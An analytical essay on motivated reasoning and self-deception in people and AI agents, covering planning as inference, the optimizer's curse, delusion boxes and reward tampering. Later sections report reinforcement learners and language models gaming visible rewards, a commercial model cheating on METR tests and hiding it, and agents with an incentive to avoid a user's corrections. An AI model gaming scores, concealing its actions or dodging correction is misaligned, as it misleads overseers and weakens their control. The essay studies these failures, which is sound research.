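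He attributes this to involuntary attention, which the brain's main reward system doesn't control. He compares it to a bad itch. You can discard one thought about the itch, but the next one will also be about the itch. Anxiety likewise restricts the parent to thoughts about the missing child. Negative valence can drive out one imagined disaster, but the next thought will still be about the child.

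This is plausible, but it makes the account harder to test. When people avoid an unpleasant thought, Byrnes can point to valence, and when they can't stop thinking it, he can point to involuntary attention. He also warns that people sometimes want to fail, like small children who pretend they can't do something easy. To make a firm prediction, he needs a way to identify involuntary attention that doesn't rely on which thoughts persist. Physical signs of anxiety might provide one. We could then check whether people avoid thoughts of disaster when calm but get stuck on them when alarmed.

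The worried parent is also a problem for Wentworth's account, since a planner seeking short-term comfort should look for a distraction. Alexander could say that reward doesn't train the circuits responsible for anxiety, which is close to Byrnes's answer. The results from Faulkner and colleagues don't support the idea that differences in pruning explain why some people dwell on bad outcomes more than others.

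### Umbrellas and tax letters

A theory of motivated reasoning also has to explain why people are often accurate about things they care about. Byrnes observes that most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella. If they are wrong, they get wet, so they have many chances to learn to check. Mistakes about politics rarely directly affect the person who makes them, so he expects far more motivated reasoning there.

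Tax letters fall in between. The consequences of ignoring them are personal and may be severe, but they can take years to arrive. One of Alexander's readers made a similar comparison with lions, where feedback is almost immediate. The speed of the punishment seems to matter as well as its size. Feedback also has to be informative. A lottery player soon learns that a ticket has lost, but nearly every ticket loses, so the result does little to correct an overestimate of the odds.

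This suggests a way to test Byrnes against Alexander. We could give people quick feedback on a task they normally avoid, such as a small weekly charge for any error in their accounts. If feedback determines how much people deceive themselves, they should soon start checking their accounts. If self-deception depends on which brain circuits handle the task, quicker feedback should make less difference. The test wouldn't be decisive, though, because Alexander's trainable circuits could also learn from the charge.

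Byrnes recommends two ways to resist the bias. One is to make being wrong less painful, for example by not building your identity around a belief. The other is to take pride in looking for your own mistakes. Both change the valence of searching for mistakes, so that people no longer need willpower to do it.

### Does Byrnes's dilemma hold?

Byrnes expects artificial agents to face the same problem. He argues that an agent must be able to direct its own thinking to do innovative science, but that this ability will leave it open to motivated reasoning.

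The first half assumes that an agent that chooses its thoughts will choose pleasant ones, but the agent could choose useful ones instead. Red-teaming the widget is like testing the business venture before accepting it. Even if thinking about failure is unpleasant, red-teaming is useful if it might lead the designer to cancel a bad launch.

*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* describes a model that plans further wherever more thought is most likely to help. When it prunes a branch, it gives the rest of the branch a value remembered from experience instead of zero. Chess programs have a simpler protection against overlooking bad outcomes. Alpha-beta search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so it has to consider how each move could lose.

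Byrnes could answer that a chess program follows a fixed rule for what to examine, so it belongs with the agents that can't direct their own thinking. He could also say that an agent in an unfamiliar situation has to guess which thoughts will be useful, and that it will learn from reward how to guess. If the agent's reward depended on how many designs it approved, it might learn that thinking about failure was a waste of time.

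Much therefore depends on whether the thought itself lowers the agent's reward. One of Alexander's readers asked how AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, learned to overcome the fear of looking at hidden parts of the map. A program rewarded for winning has no such fear, because finding an enemy army doesn't lower its reward and may help it win. A person who opens a tax letter, by contrast, feels bad immediately, even if opening it was the right decision. Byrnes's argument works well for agents that resemble the person in this respect, but it doesn't establish that every self-directing agent must.

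Byrnes expects able agents to learn habits that correct most of the bias. He suggests, half-jokingly, that we should send AIs to rationality workshops, but adds that a sufficiently smart AI would seek out this training or reinvent the material itself.

His umbrella example suggests that these habits will develop most easily where mistakes have serious consequences that appear quickly. Elsewhere, the agent would have to apply lessons learned in other situations. Intelligence could also make the problem worse, because an agent that better predicts where an argument leads can avoid it sooner.

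The box experiment is a discouraging precedent because people whose pruning reduced their earnings pruned as much as those whose earnings were unaffected, even though they were playing for money and had practised with the payoffs. But they had only an hour and a half to learn to stop, and they saw only the results of the moves they made, not what they would have earned by accepting the loss.

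## Can planning itself produce wishful beliefs?

Pruning made the people in the box experiment too pessimistic, but planning can also make an agent too optimistic. Some planners start by assuming they will succeed, and this assumption can bias their beliefs about the world. Others estimate the value of many plans and choose the one with the highest estimate, which is often an overestimate.

### Starting from success

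Most planners work forwards, from actions to their likely results. Planning as inference works backwards, by assuming that things have gone well and inferring which actions probably led to that. Researchers already have good algorithms for inferring causes from effects, and planning as inference lets them use those algorithms to choose actions.

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard version. It adds an imaginary event, "success", to each step of the agent's model, and ties its probability to the reward r:

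P(success | state, action) = eʳ

The exponential is convenient because eᵃ × eᵇ = eᵃ⁺ᵇ. The probability of succeeding at every step therefore depends only on the total reward. (A probability can't exceed 1, so strictly speaking no reward can be above zero. Subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them solves this without changing the results below.)

Suppose an agent can take a safe action that gives a reward of 1, or a risky one that gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise. The safe action is better, since the risky one yields only 0.5 on average. Before it considers success, the agent treats the two actions as equally likely.

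| | Prior probability | Reward | eʳ | Prior × eʳ | Probability given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 1 | 2.7 | 1.36 | 15% |
| Risky, lucky | 0.05 | 5 | 148.4 | 7.42 | 80% |
| Risky, unlucky | 0.45 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 5% |

Conditioning on success picks the risky action about 85 per cent of the time. It also raises the probability that the risky action pays off from 10 per cent to about 94 per cent. An agent that used these numbers as a forecast would expect an average reward of about 4.2 but receive about 0.6.

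The arithmetic is correct, but it is the wrong calculation, because the planner treats its own success as something it has already observed. Similarly, many people who became rich overnight did so by gambling, and all of their gambles paid off, but that is no reason to gamble.

In Levine's diagnosis, the method lets the agent choose its luck as well as its actions, and charges it a penalty for departing from the true odds. The agent values the risky action at

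ln(0.1 × e⁵ + 0.9 × e⁰) ≈ 2.76

This is the average reward at the imagined odds (4.71) minus a penalty of 1.96 for moving the odds from 10 to 94 per cent, apart from rounding.

This kind of planning also makes bad outcomes seem less likely. If the unlikely outcome had a reward of -5 instead of 5, its probability would fall from 10 per cent to 0.07 per cent. A delivery robot that planned like this could drive down an icy street as if the ice weren't there. Levine warns that such policies can end in disaster. The problem disappears when each action has only one possible outcome, because there are then no probabilities to distort.

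### Holding the odds fixed

The correction is to let the inference change only the agent's actions, while the probability of each outcome stays where it was. The two actions are then worth their true averages, 1 and 0.5, and the agent picks the safe one with probability

e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰·⁵) ≈ 62%

It still picks the risky action 38 per cent of the time, because this kind of planner is designed to keep some variety in its actions. But it no longer believes that the risky action will probably pay off.

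Doubling every reward shows how different the two planners are. The corrected planner would then pick the safe action 73 per cent of the time, while the uncorrected one would pick the risky action 99.7 per cent of the time.

Levine calls the correction "perhaps a bit unsatisfying", because it departs from the simple procedure of writing down a model and conditioning on success. The correction also assumes the agent already knows the odds, which it can't in an unfamiliar world. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) studies agents that must learn how their world works, and recommends a modified method called K-learning.

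Planning as inference can avoid producing wishful beliefs, but only if the planner keeps track of what it controls. A comment on *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post that attributes excuses to a conflict between two planners, suggests that the brain plans by inference but doesn't keep careful track of what it controls. In the person playing a computer game at bedtime, one part of the brain predicts that they will keep playing, and another requires that they not be tired tomorrow. If neither changes, the brain can reconcile them only by changing its belief that staying up will make the player tired, so the player decides that half an hour won't matter.

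The reader offered this as a hunch, but we could test it. If it is right, the player should underestimate how tired they will be after a late night, but correctly judge how tired a friend would be after the same night.

Another reader thinks that messy systems naturally have this confusion. Prediction infers what will happen from what you see, control chooses what you do based on what you want to happen, and wishful thinking infers what you see from what you want to happen. A system that has learned one large web of correlations can follow them in any direction, so it needs some pressure to avoid wishful thinking. The reader's example is diffusion planning, in which a program gradually turns random noise into a complete plan. The program forms its predictions and actions together, and it performs well.

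### Must a thermostat expect to succeed?

A third reader, a control engineer, makes the stronger claim that any controller has to expect success. Suppose a heating controller has a target of 20 degrees. It chooses the output that it predicts will bring the room to 20, so it always forecasts 20. If the heater is weaker than in the controller's model, the controller will keep forecasting 20 and keep being wrong. The engineer compares this to a sports coach telling the team to believe that they can win. Players who aim to score as many points as possible don't need this belief, because they can think they will probably lose and still try their hardest.

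One objection, which seems right, is that a controller has to predict the result of each option to choose between them. For example, it might predict 17 degrees at one heater setting and 20 at another. The forecast of 20 follows from the choice of setting, and it is accurate if the model is. If the heater is weak and the controller has no information about this, its error comes from ignorance. The forecast would be wishful only if the controller had evidence that the heater was weak and disregarded it because its goal was a warm room.

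### Desires as predictions

In active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, assuming success is central to how the brain works. According to the theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce the errors in its predictions, either by revising a prediction or by acting to make it come true. A desire, on this view, is a prediction that the brain holds too firmly to revise. For example, a hungry person's brain predicts a healthy level of blood sugar, detects that the level is low, and corrects the error by making the person eat.

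The best-known objection is the dark room problem, which *The Problems with Prediction* describes as a cluster of related concerns. If brains want to avoid surprises, why don't people shut themselves in a dark, silent room, where nothing unexpected happens?

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) reply to the objection that a brain that minimises prediction error would keep a person in a dark room, where little is unexpected. They argue that the brain makes optimistic predictions. It expects to be fed, so prediction error grows the longer the person stays in the room, until the person leaves to find food. Van de Cruys and colleagues accept that agents start out more confident than the evidence warrants, but argue that agents need this confidence because some good outcomes happen only if someone first acts as though they were attainable. They cite the placebo effect,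 in which confidently expecting relief reduces pain. They add that if someone expects too much, disappointment soon lowers their confidence.

Van de Cruys and colleagues conclude that there is "no essential difference" between desires and predictions. If they are right, wanting something always involves some tendency to believe it against the evidence. The strong thesis, that any optimiser filters its observations by nature, would then be almost true by definition for brains.

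Sun and Firestone (2020), in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, doubt that the reply works. They add a drip and a thermostat to the dark room, so that it meets every bodily need, and point out that people would still leave. Defenders could say that people also predict going on hikes and spending evenings with friends. But a hermit's optimistic predictions would be different, because a hermit wants different things. To know which predictions are optimistic, we have to know what the person desires, but the theory was supposed to do without desires.

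Sun and Firestone also ask about pessimistic predictions. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash or ask friends to keep an eye on them. If predictions drive people to fulfil them, this prediction should make the person drink more instead.

A defender might answer that only some predictions drive action. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that precise predictions about the body's own movements do this, and that the brain learns when to act and when to revise its beliefs. But then something in the brain has to mark certain predictions as ones to make true, and that mark has most of the functions of a desire.

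Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, make a more technical objection. In these theories, the brain weighs each prediction against the evidence according to how precise it takes each to be. A simple version is

believed position = (p × predicted position + s × sensed position) / (p + s)

where p and s are the two weights. Suppose your hand is by your side, at 0 cm, and you want to grasp a mug 40 cm away. The theory has your brain predict that the hand is already at the mug. If p is 9 and s is 1, your brain places the hand at 36 cm, and reflexes move the arm to remove the error. If p is 1 and s is 9, it places the hand at 4 cm, which is nearly right, but the prediction is now too weak to move the arm.

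Giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the sensory evidence, so a single prediction can't be both a desire and a belief that responds to evidence. The theory has to say that the brain turns down its perception of a movement until the movement is complete. Yon and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with evidence that people monitor a reach as they make it and adjust when something disturbs it. They also mention people with addictions, who can feel compelled to take a drug that they don't expect to enjoy.

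Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, and object only to the idea that no level does. They think some newer versions of the theory could restore the distinction, because these versions have one set of predictions about the world and another about the actions an agent could take. This remedy would be similar to Levine's, and would remove the reason for thinking that every desire distorts belief.

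### Craving as a forced prediction

The writer Kaj Sotala takes a middle position, that only some desires work by inserting false predictions. He calls these desires cravings, a term from Buddhism. Ribbonfarm's *Predictable Identities 27* (2020) summarises his account of suffering, in which the mind swings between two unpleasant views of the world that contradict each other.

In one of Sotala's examples, someone has broken a promise to a friend. One craving predicts "I will stop feeling guilty", which favours confessing. Another predicts "nobody will be angry with me", which favours keeping quiet, because the friend would be angry about the confession. Keeping quiet brings back the guilt, so the person keeps switching between the two options.

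Sotala compares this to binocular rivalry. When one eye is shown a face and the other a house, people see the face and the house by turns, as if the brain kept testing each explanation and rejecting it. Craving differs in that at least one of the competing signals comes from a desire, which the brain treats as if it were evidence. A person who badly wants someone to be interested in them may therefore find signs of interest in whatever the other person does. The senses still limit the effect. Imagining a painkiller doesn't stop the pain, so someone in pain still has to take one.

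On this account, people can also pursue goals without craving. Suppose the best available plan gives someone a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Without craving, they would focus on securing that 10 per cent chance, whereas craving would make them refuse to accept the odds and keep looking for a plan in which death seemed less likely. Sotala grants that refusing is sometimes useful, because the estimate might be wrong and a better plan might exist.

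A reader objected that if suffering came from a conflict between incompatible signals, binocular rivalry should be unpleasant, and it isn't. Sotala agreed that this counted against his theory, and said he had since thought of a better explanation. The objection doesn't affect his claim about false beliefs, but he supports that claim mainly with introspection and analogy. Another reader doubted that craving was a separate system, and proposed that any motivation can override what we know from experience if it is strong enough.

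Binocular rivalry may depend on desire more than Sotala's comparison implies. Haas, in *Can Hierarchical Predictive Coding Explain Binocular Rivalry?*, argues that reward affects rivalry and that the usual predictive account can't explain this. An optimism bias might explain it, but only by giving up the idea that the visual system aims purely at accuracy. This fits poorly with Alexander's view that the brain keeps reward away from perception, though two conflicting images provide unusually little evidence about what is there.

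### The best of ten worthless plans

An agent can also become too optimistic without ever assuming success, as the delivery robot did when it chose an overrated alley. Suppose an agent compares ten plans that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 1.54 on average. An agent that picks the plan with the highest estimate and trusts the estimate will therefore overvalue the plan by that amount on average.

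*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its example with three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85. With a hundred options it would be 2.5, so carefully comparing more options makes the problem worse. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected some of the simulated figures, but the disappointment still shrank as the true values of the options moved further apart.

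The remedy they propose is Bayesian. If the true values of plans vary around an average m with variance v, and the estimates have errors with variance w, the agent should replace each estimate x with

m + (x − m) × v / (v + w)

Suppose m is 0, and v and w are both 1. The plan with the highest estimate out of ten will then have an estimated value of about 2.18 on average, but a true value of about half that. The formula halves every estimate, so the agent's expectation is right on average. The agent still picks the same plan, because all the estimates are equally noisy.

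If some estimates are noisier than others, the correction can also change which plan the agent should choose. Suppose plan A is estimated at 3 with an error variance of 3, and plan B at 2 with an error variance of 1. The formula reduces A to 0.75 and B to 1, so the agent should choose B. Smith and Winkler call this "disciplined skepticism".

The agent still has to find out how much plans really vary. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician who published an overlapping paper a year after Smith and Winkler, notes that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which estimates the real variation from the whole set of options. Estimates of the ten worthless plans would differ by about as much as noise alone would produce, so the method would usually pull them most of the way back towards their average.

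### Errors that feed on each other

Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, can compound the problem. The learner stores an estimated value for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the value of the action it took towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. But it treats the action with the highest estimate as the best, so it tends to use a value that is too high.

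If the next state offers ten worthless actions with errors like those above, the learner will overestimate that state's value by 1.54 on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, 90 per cent of this error passes to the state before it, which adds a new error. Over a long chain of such states, the overestimate would climb towards 1.54 / (1 − 0.9) = 15.4, even though every state's true value is zero. Real learners usually overestimate less because experience averages out part of the noise.

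The standard correction is double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010. The learner keeps two sets of estimates based on different experience, and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it. The errors that made an action look best in one set are unlikely to recur in the other. In the example with ten worthless actions, the estimated value of the chosen action would then average 0.

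Double Q-learning can make the learner too pessimistic, though. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another is worth 0, with the same errors as before. Taking the higher estimate gives 1.20 on average. Double Q-learning gives 0.76, because one set of estimates picks the wrong action 24 per cent of the time. Some later methods go further and use the lower of two estimates, since overestimates spread more easily than underestimates. This is because the learner favours actions it overrates and avoids those it underrates.

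### Searching a flawed model

An agent that plans with a learned world model can become more likely to act on the model's errors when it compares more plans. Suppose that for one route in a thousand, the delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through a wall, which makes the route look faster than any real one. If the robot compares ten routes, it has about a 1 per cent chance of including such a route. If it compares 10,000, it will almost certainly include one, choose it and hit the wall.

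More search can leave the agent better off when plans differ in true value and the errors are ordinary noise. In the example where v and w were both 1, the best-looking of ten plans has an average true value of 1.09, and the best-looking of a hundred has an average of 1.77. The agent is more disappointed with a hundred plans, but also better off. Extra search becomes dangerous when the model contains rare, very large errors, because a thorough planner will find them.

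MOReL penalises an agent for entering states where its models disagree. This guards against such errors unless every model has learned the same mistake, which is possible because they all train on the same data. An agent can also limit its plans to a few steps, since He et al. found that MuZero's errors grew with the length of the plan. It can replan after every step using what it observes. If a collision would do little harm, the agent can try the route, and its model will then learn about the wall.

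One reader of *Why Motivated Reasoning?* thinks people may do something similar to themselves. When one part of a mind proposes ideas and another evaluates them, the proposer can end up exploiting the evaluator's mistakes. Someone who wants to keep playing might consider ten excuses and choose the most convincing, which is likely to be the one whose flaw is hardest to spot.

### Wishful thinking or plain error?

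We can separate these cases by changing the agent's goal and checking whether its estimates change too. They do change in the uncorrected version of planning as inference. Cutting the prize for the risky action from 5 to 1 lowers the agent's estimated probability of winning it from 94 to 23 per cent, and cutting the prize to zero returns the estimate to the correct 10 per cent. The belief depends on the reward, so this is biased updating. If the brain works as active inference and Sotala's account of craving describe, people update in the same biased way.

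An agent looking for the worst plan would use the same ten noisy estimates, and its estimate of the plan it picked would be 1.54 too low. None of the estimates is biased towards what the agent wants, and someone with no stake in the outcome could make the same mistake. The optimiser's curse, the inflated values in Q-learning and the route through the wall are therefore ordinary statistical errors. They still leave the agent with a false belief that happens to suit it, so an observer could easily mistake them for wishful thinking.

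Statistical error turns into filtering when the agent's goals determine which estimates it checks. Suppose a manager commissions a forecast for a plan that is really worth 0, again with a standard error of 1. If the forecast is negative, the manager throws it away, commissions another and accepts that one even if it is also negative. The forecast the manager accepts will be 0.40 on average, although each forecast is unbiased. A manager who hoped to cancel the plan would throw away positive forecasts instead and accept an average of −0.40.

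## When does an agent gain by deceiving its own senses?

A manager who throws away bad forecasts still depends on what the forecasters send, but an agent that controls its own sensors can change what it receives. In the simplest case, the delivery robot covers its lens to avoid losing reward for seeing ice. Whether an agent gains by such tampering depends mainly on whether its goal concerns its observations or the world.

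### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), imagine a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. At each step the agent sends an action to the world and a short program to the box, which uses the program to rewrite the agent's next observation. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents would use the box. All four are idealised learners that consider every computable world consistent with their experience, which no real computer could do. They differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

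The reward-seeking agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation, and it can program the box to replace every reward with 1. Let p be its confidence that the box exists, and r the average reward it would earn without using it. Using the box is worth at least p. Honest work is worth at most pr + (1 − p), which generously assumes that it would earn the maximum if there were no box. The agent will therefore use the box once

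p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that earns 0.5 honestly will use the box by the time it is two-thirds confident that the box exists. If it earned 0.9 honestly, it would need to be 91 per cent confident.

The goal-seeking agent gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. If it can forge the right observations in one step but would need five to reach the goal itself, it will use the box when p exceeds 2¹⁻⁵, or about 6 per cent.

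The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. It keeps meeting things in the world that it didn't predict, while the box can show it the same thing forever. This is the dark room problem again, except that this agent does choose the unchanging observations.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can through its observations. Suppose eight worlds are equally likely, and each unaltered observation rules out half the remaining worlds. After three observations, the agent knows which world it is in. If it instead looks at images it programmed itself for those three steps, it will see the same images in all eight worlds and rule out none. The agent therefore has no use for the box, except perhaps to find out how the box works.

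Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. They assume that the agent has explored enough to become as confident in the box as it needs to be. For the knowledge-seeking agent, they claim only that a version that chooses its actions with full knowledge of how the world works won't use the box consistently.

The reward-seeking agent only has to overwrite its reward, so it can use the box and leave the rest of its observations accurate. The other two agents that use the box have to replace the observations themselves, so they can no longer perceive their environment.

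Ring and Orseau then consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's program. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box gets the maximum reward for as long as its program survives, so in the simple case they analyse, it behaves like an agent that cares only about survival. It needs accurate information about anything that might threaten it. The prediction-seeking agent needs the same information, but it risks making a wrong prediction whenever it receives an unaltered observation.

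### Wanting the picture or the parcel

For all three agents that use the box, utility depends on what they observe. To see why this matters, suppose the delivery robot can either try to deliver a parcel, which works 90 per cent of the time, or cover its lens with a photograph of the parcel on the customer's doorstep.

| Plan | Chance that the camera shows the parcel on the doorstep | Chance that the parcel is there |
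|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 90% | 90% |
| Tape up the photograph | 100% | 0% |

A robot that values the picture will tape up the photograph, while one that values the parcel's arrival will try to deliver it. Both robots can have the same world model and correctly predict that the photograph will leave the parcel in the van. The first robot tapes up the photograph anyway because its goal depends only on the picture.

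Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes building agents of the second kind, which first learn a model of the world from their actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of the world in that model. He compares this with how he thinks about his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from that belief. He also watches films without confusing their false images with the real world.

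To evaluate the photograph, such an agent first uses its current model to predict that the camera would show a doorstep while the parcel stayed in the van. It then applies its current utility function to that prediction and gets 0, compared with 0.9 for trying to deliver.

The robot's later belief is one more fact about the predicted future, and its utility function gives that fact no weight. The calculation is therefore the same even if the robot would later look at the photograph, believe it had delivered the parcel and be satisfied.

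Tampering also has a downside for this kind of agent, because it needs accurate observations to make good choices later. In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent earns 1 for each correct prediction of the next value, and it can overwrite its own view of the variable. If it watches the variable, it is certain three times out of four and has to guess the fourth time, for an average of 0.875. If it overwrites its view, it has to guess every time, for an average of 0.5.

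Hibbard gives two such examples and no general proof. He also notes that tampering would not harm the agent in a world without randomness, since an agent that had fully learned such a world could predict it without looking. That agent would still gain nothing by tampering, but it would no longer have a reason to keep its sensors clear.

### Altering the reward

A reinforcement learner's reward comes from a physical process that the agent may be able to interfere with in two places. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish tampering with the program that calculates the reward from tampering with the information the program receives.

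They illustrate the first with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but they mistakenly gave it a reward of 1 for each rock and -1 for each diamond. The agent can flip the sign of either reward by standing on a tile, or visit a user who will correct both. A standard learner will make both rewards positive, then push everything into the goal area, for a total reward of 2 if there is one rock and one diamond.

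The remedy is to judge every plan by the current reward program. Under that program, collecting the rock and the diamond is worth 1 − 1 = 0, whatever reward the altered program would give later. Collecting only the rock is worth 1, so the agent has no reason to change the settings.

However, the same reasoning gives the agent a reason to avoid the user, because after a correction it would start collecting diamonds, which are worth −1 under its current reward program. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe another version that plans as if its reward program will never change. This agent neither seeks nor avoids corrections, but it also won't protect the program from accidents. Both versions assume, among other things, that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward program. If others could read the program, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that it would cooperate.

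In the second kind of tampering, the agent could, for example, stick small pictures of diamonds to its lens. Everitt and colleagues analyse Hibbard's proposed remedy, which is to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of the image. An agent that has stuck the pictures there should believe they are fake. But the reward program also has to interpret the beliefs correctly. If one model records 90 per cent confidence in a diamond as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained version records it as (0.1, 0.9), the program would reward the opposite of what it should.

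### Buckets and sprinklers

An agent can avoid tampering with its senses by judging plans against its current goal, but this doesn't protect an agent that doesn't plan. Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that led to reward more frequent, and that can include tampering.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a small test of this in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. An agent is supposed to water tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The reward is the number of plants that look watered, and the agent can make them all look watered by putting a bucket over its head. Leike and colleagues trained two then-recent algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and both learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

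Neither algorithm learns a world model, so the agents probably had no beliefs about the tomatoes. They did what the reward encouraged. Leike and colleagues accept that the test may seem unfair, since the agent cannot know that the bucket isn't a clever solution, such as a sprinkler that waters all the plants at once.

The sprinkler also shows how an agent that values the world itself can go wrong. Such an agent might be able to keep eight out of ten plants watered by walking around, but be 90 per cent confident that the bucket is a sprinkler that would water all ten. The bucket has an expected value of nine plants, so the agent will choose it. Once the bucket is on, the plants will look watered whether or not it is a sprinkler, so the agent will stay 90 per cent confident and see no evidence that could correct it if it is wrong.

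This agent has a reason to take the bucket off and check, though, because if it finds dry plants, it can go back to watering them. An agent that values only the sight of watered plants would gain nothing from checking.

Hibbard points out that the designer has to specify the goal before the agent has learned its model, so the specification may not match anything in the model. If an agent has never seen a dry plant that looked watered, its model may have a single variable for looking watered and being watered. Its goal would then refer to that variable, and the agent might pursue the appearance without any change in what it was designed to value.

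An agent that has to learn its goal can also shift the evidence towards goals that are easier to satisfy, a problem that *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers. For example, the robot might assign equal probability to a customer wanting a parcel upstairs, where it succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and in the hall, where it always succeeds. If it asks and follows the answer, its expected success rate is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 80 per cent.

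Now suppose the robot can play itself a recording of the customer saying "hall". If it accepts any such message as genuine, and judges the plan by the goal it will have afterwards, it will expect to succeed every time. If it remembers where the message came from, it will still see only a 50 per cent chance that the customer wants the parcel in the hall, so it should ask the customer. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, an agent that learns in this second way would influence the user's feedback only to make it more informative. But the designer has to tell the agent how to interpret feedback, and may not have allowed for feedback that the agent has corrupted.

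### Language models and their scores

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) repeated the tomato test with four language models, which received the grid as text and had no extra training. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 on the visible reward but 3.4 on the hidden measure of how many plants were really watered. Two other models also had a gap between the two scores. The fourth, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, scored 5.0 on both.

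This is weak evidence that the models tried to fool themselves or anyone else. Çağatan and Zhao didn't tell them the goal, so a model could have wandered into the bucket without knowing the effect. An agent that stayed there could have earned a visible reward of about 55, far more than any of the models earned.

Their training experiments are more informative, although they didn't include the tomato test. In one, a boat is supposed to complete laps but earns reward for entering certain squares in the right direction. Smaller language models trained on this reward learned to move back and forth over a single square. The two largest ended up with a visible reward of about 22 and a true score near zero. Before training, the models had done badly on both measures, so the gap came from training on the visible reward.

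Commercial models also interfere with how people score them. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, but they had little reason to exaggerate the cheating. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges some instances in its documentation.

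The cheating made the model's ability hard to measure. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Counting cheating as failure, as METR normally does (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*), gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026), which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test.

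Some of these examples do not involve sensor tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from gaming, in which an agent exploits a flaw in the scoring rule without interfering with the scoring process. The boat is a clear case of gaming, because the program detects each move correctly but rewards the wrong thing.

### Fooling the scorer and fooling oneself

An agent can game a score while holding accurate beliefs, which often help it do so. If the delivery company checks the doorstep with its own camera, the robot could hold the photograph in front of that camera and keep its own view clear. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent loses useful information by tampering with observations it shares with the scorer, so it has a stronger incentive to tamper when their observations are separate. People who test language models usually use a separate scorer, so a model can mislead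 the scorer without misleading itself.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model tried to cover its tracks. This suggests that it could distinguish what it had done from what it was supposed to do, although it might also have learned concealment as a habit. (Whether a model can talk itself into believing that it followed the rules is a separate question.)

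We could find out what the robot believes by giving it a new goal, such as bringing the parcel back. A robot that had fooled only the company would go to the van. A robot that had taped the photograph over its own lens and then forgotten doing so might go to the doorstep. It would be like the official who plants false records and later believes them.

People can't erase their memories at will, so someone who wants to keep a comforting belief usually has to avoid the evidence against it. For example, a traveller who is running late and wants to keep believing they can catch their train has to avoid checking their watch, because a single glance could destroy the belief. A traveller who cares more about catching the train than about keeping the belief has a good reason to look, since knowing the time will help them decide whether to run.

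Avoiding the watch can also reveal what the traveller really thinks. An honest estimate should stay the same on average after a glance, so someone who expects the glance to lower their confidence is already less confident than they claim. Not looking doesn't prove self-deception, though, since an anxious traveller with an honest estimate might also avoid looking, even when it takes no effort.

The robot that fooled the company's camera does not have this problem, because seeing the parcel in the van will not lower its score, however often it checks.

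## How can biased belief be told apart from preference or honest doubt?

A traveller who won't check their watch may be protecting a comforting belief, or may not mind missing the train. Most behaviour that looks like filtering is ambiguous in this way, because a choice depends on both what an agent believes and what it wants, and an observer sees only the choice.

### Three people without umbrellas

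Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers a person's utility by 1 unit. Joan thinks the probability of rain is 0.1 and would lose 8 units if she got wet, so she expects to lose 0.8 by going without. Peter thinks the probability is 0.4 and would lose 2 units, so he also expects to lose 0.8. Both leave the umbrella at home. If the evidence supports 0.4, Joan is too optimistic, while Peter doesn't care much about getting wet. A lighter umbrella wouldn't reveal the difference, since both would start carrying one once the loss from carrying it fell below 0.8.

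A weak forecast might distinguish Joan from Peter. Suppose a forecast of rain is 1.4 times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. After hearing it, Joan puts the chance of rain at 13.5 per cent and expects to lose 1.08 by going without an umbrella, so she takes it. Peter raises his estimate to 48 per cent and expects to lose 0.97, so he still leaves his at home.

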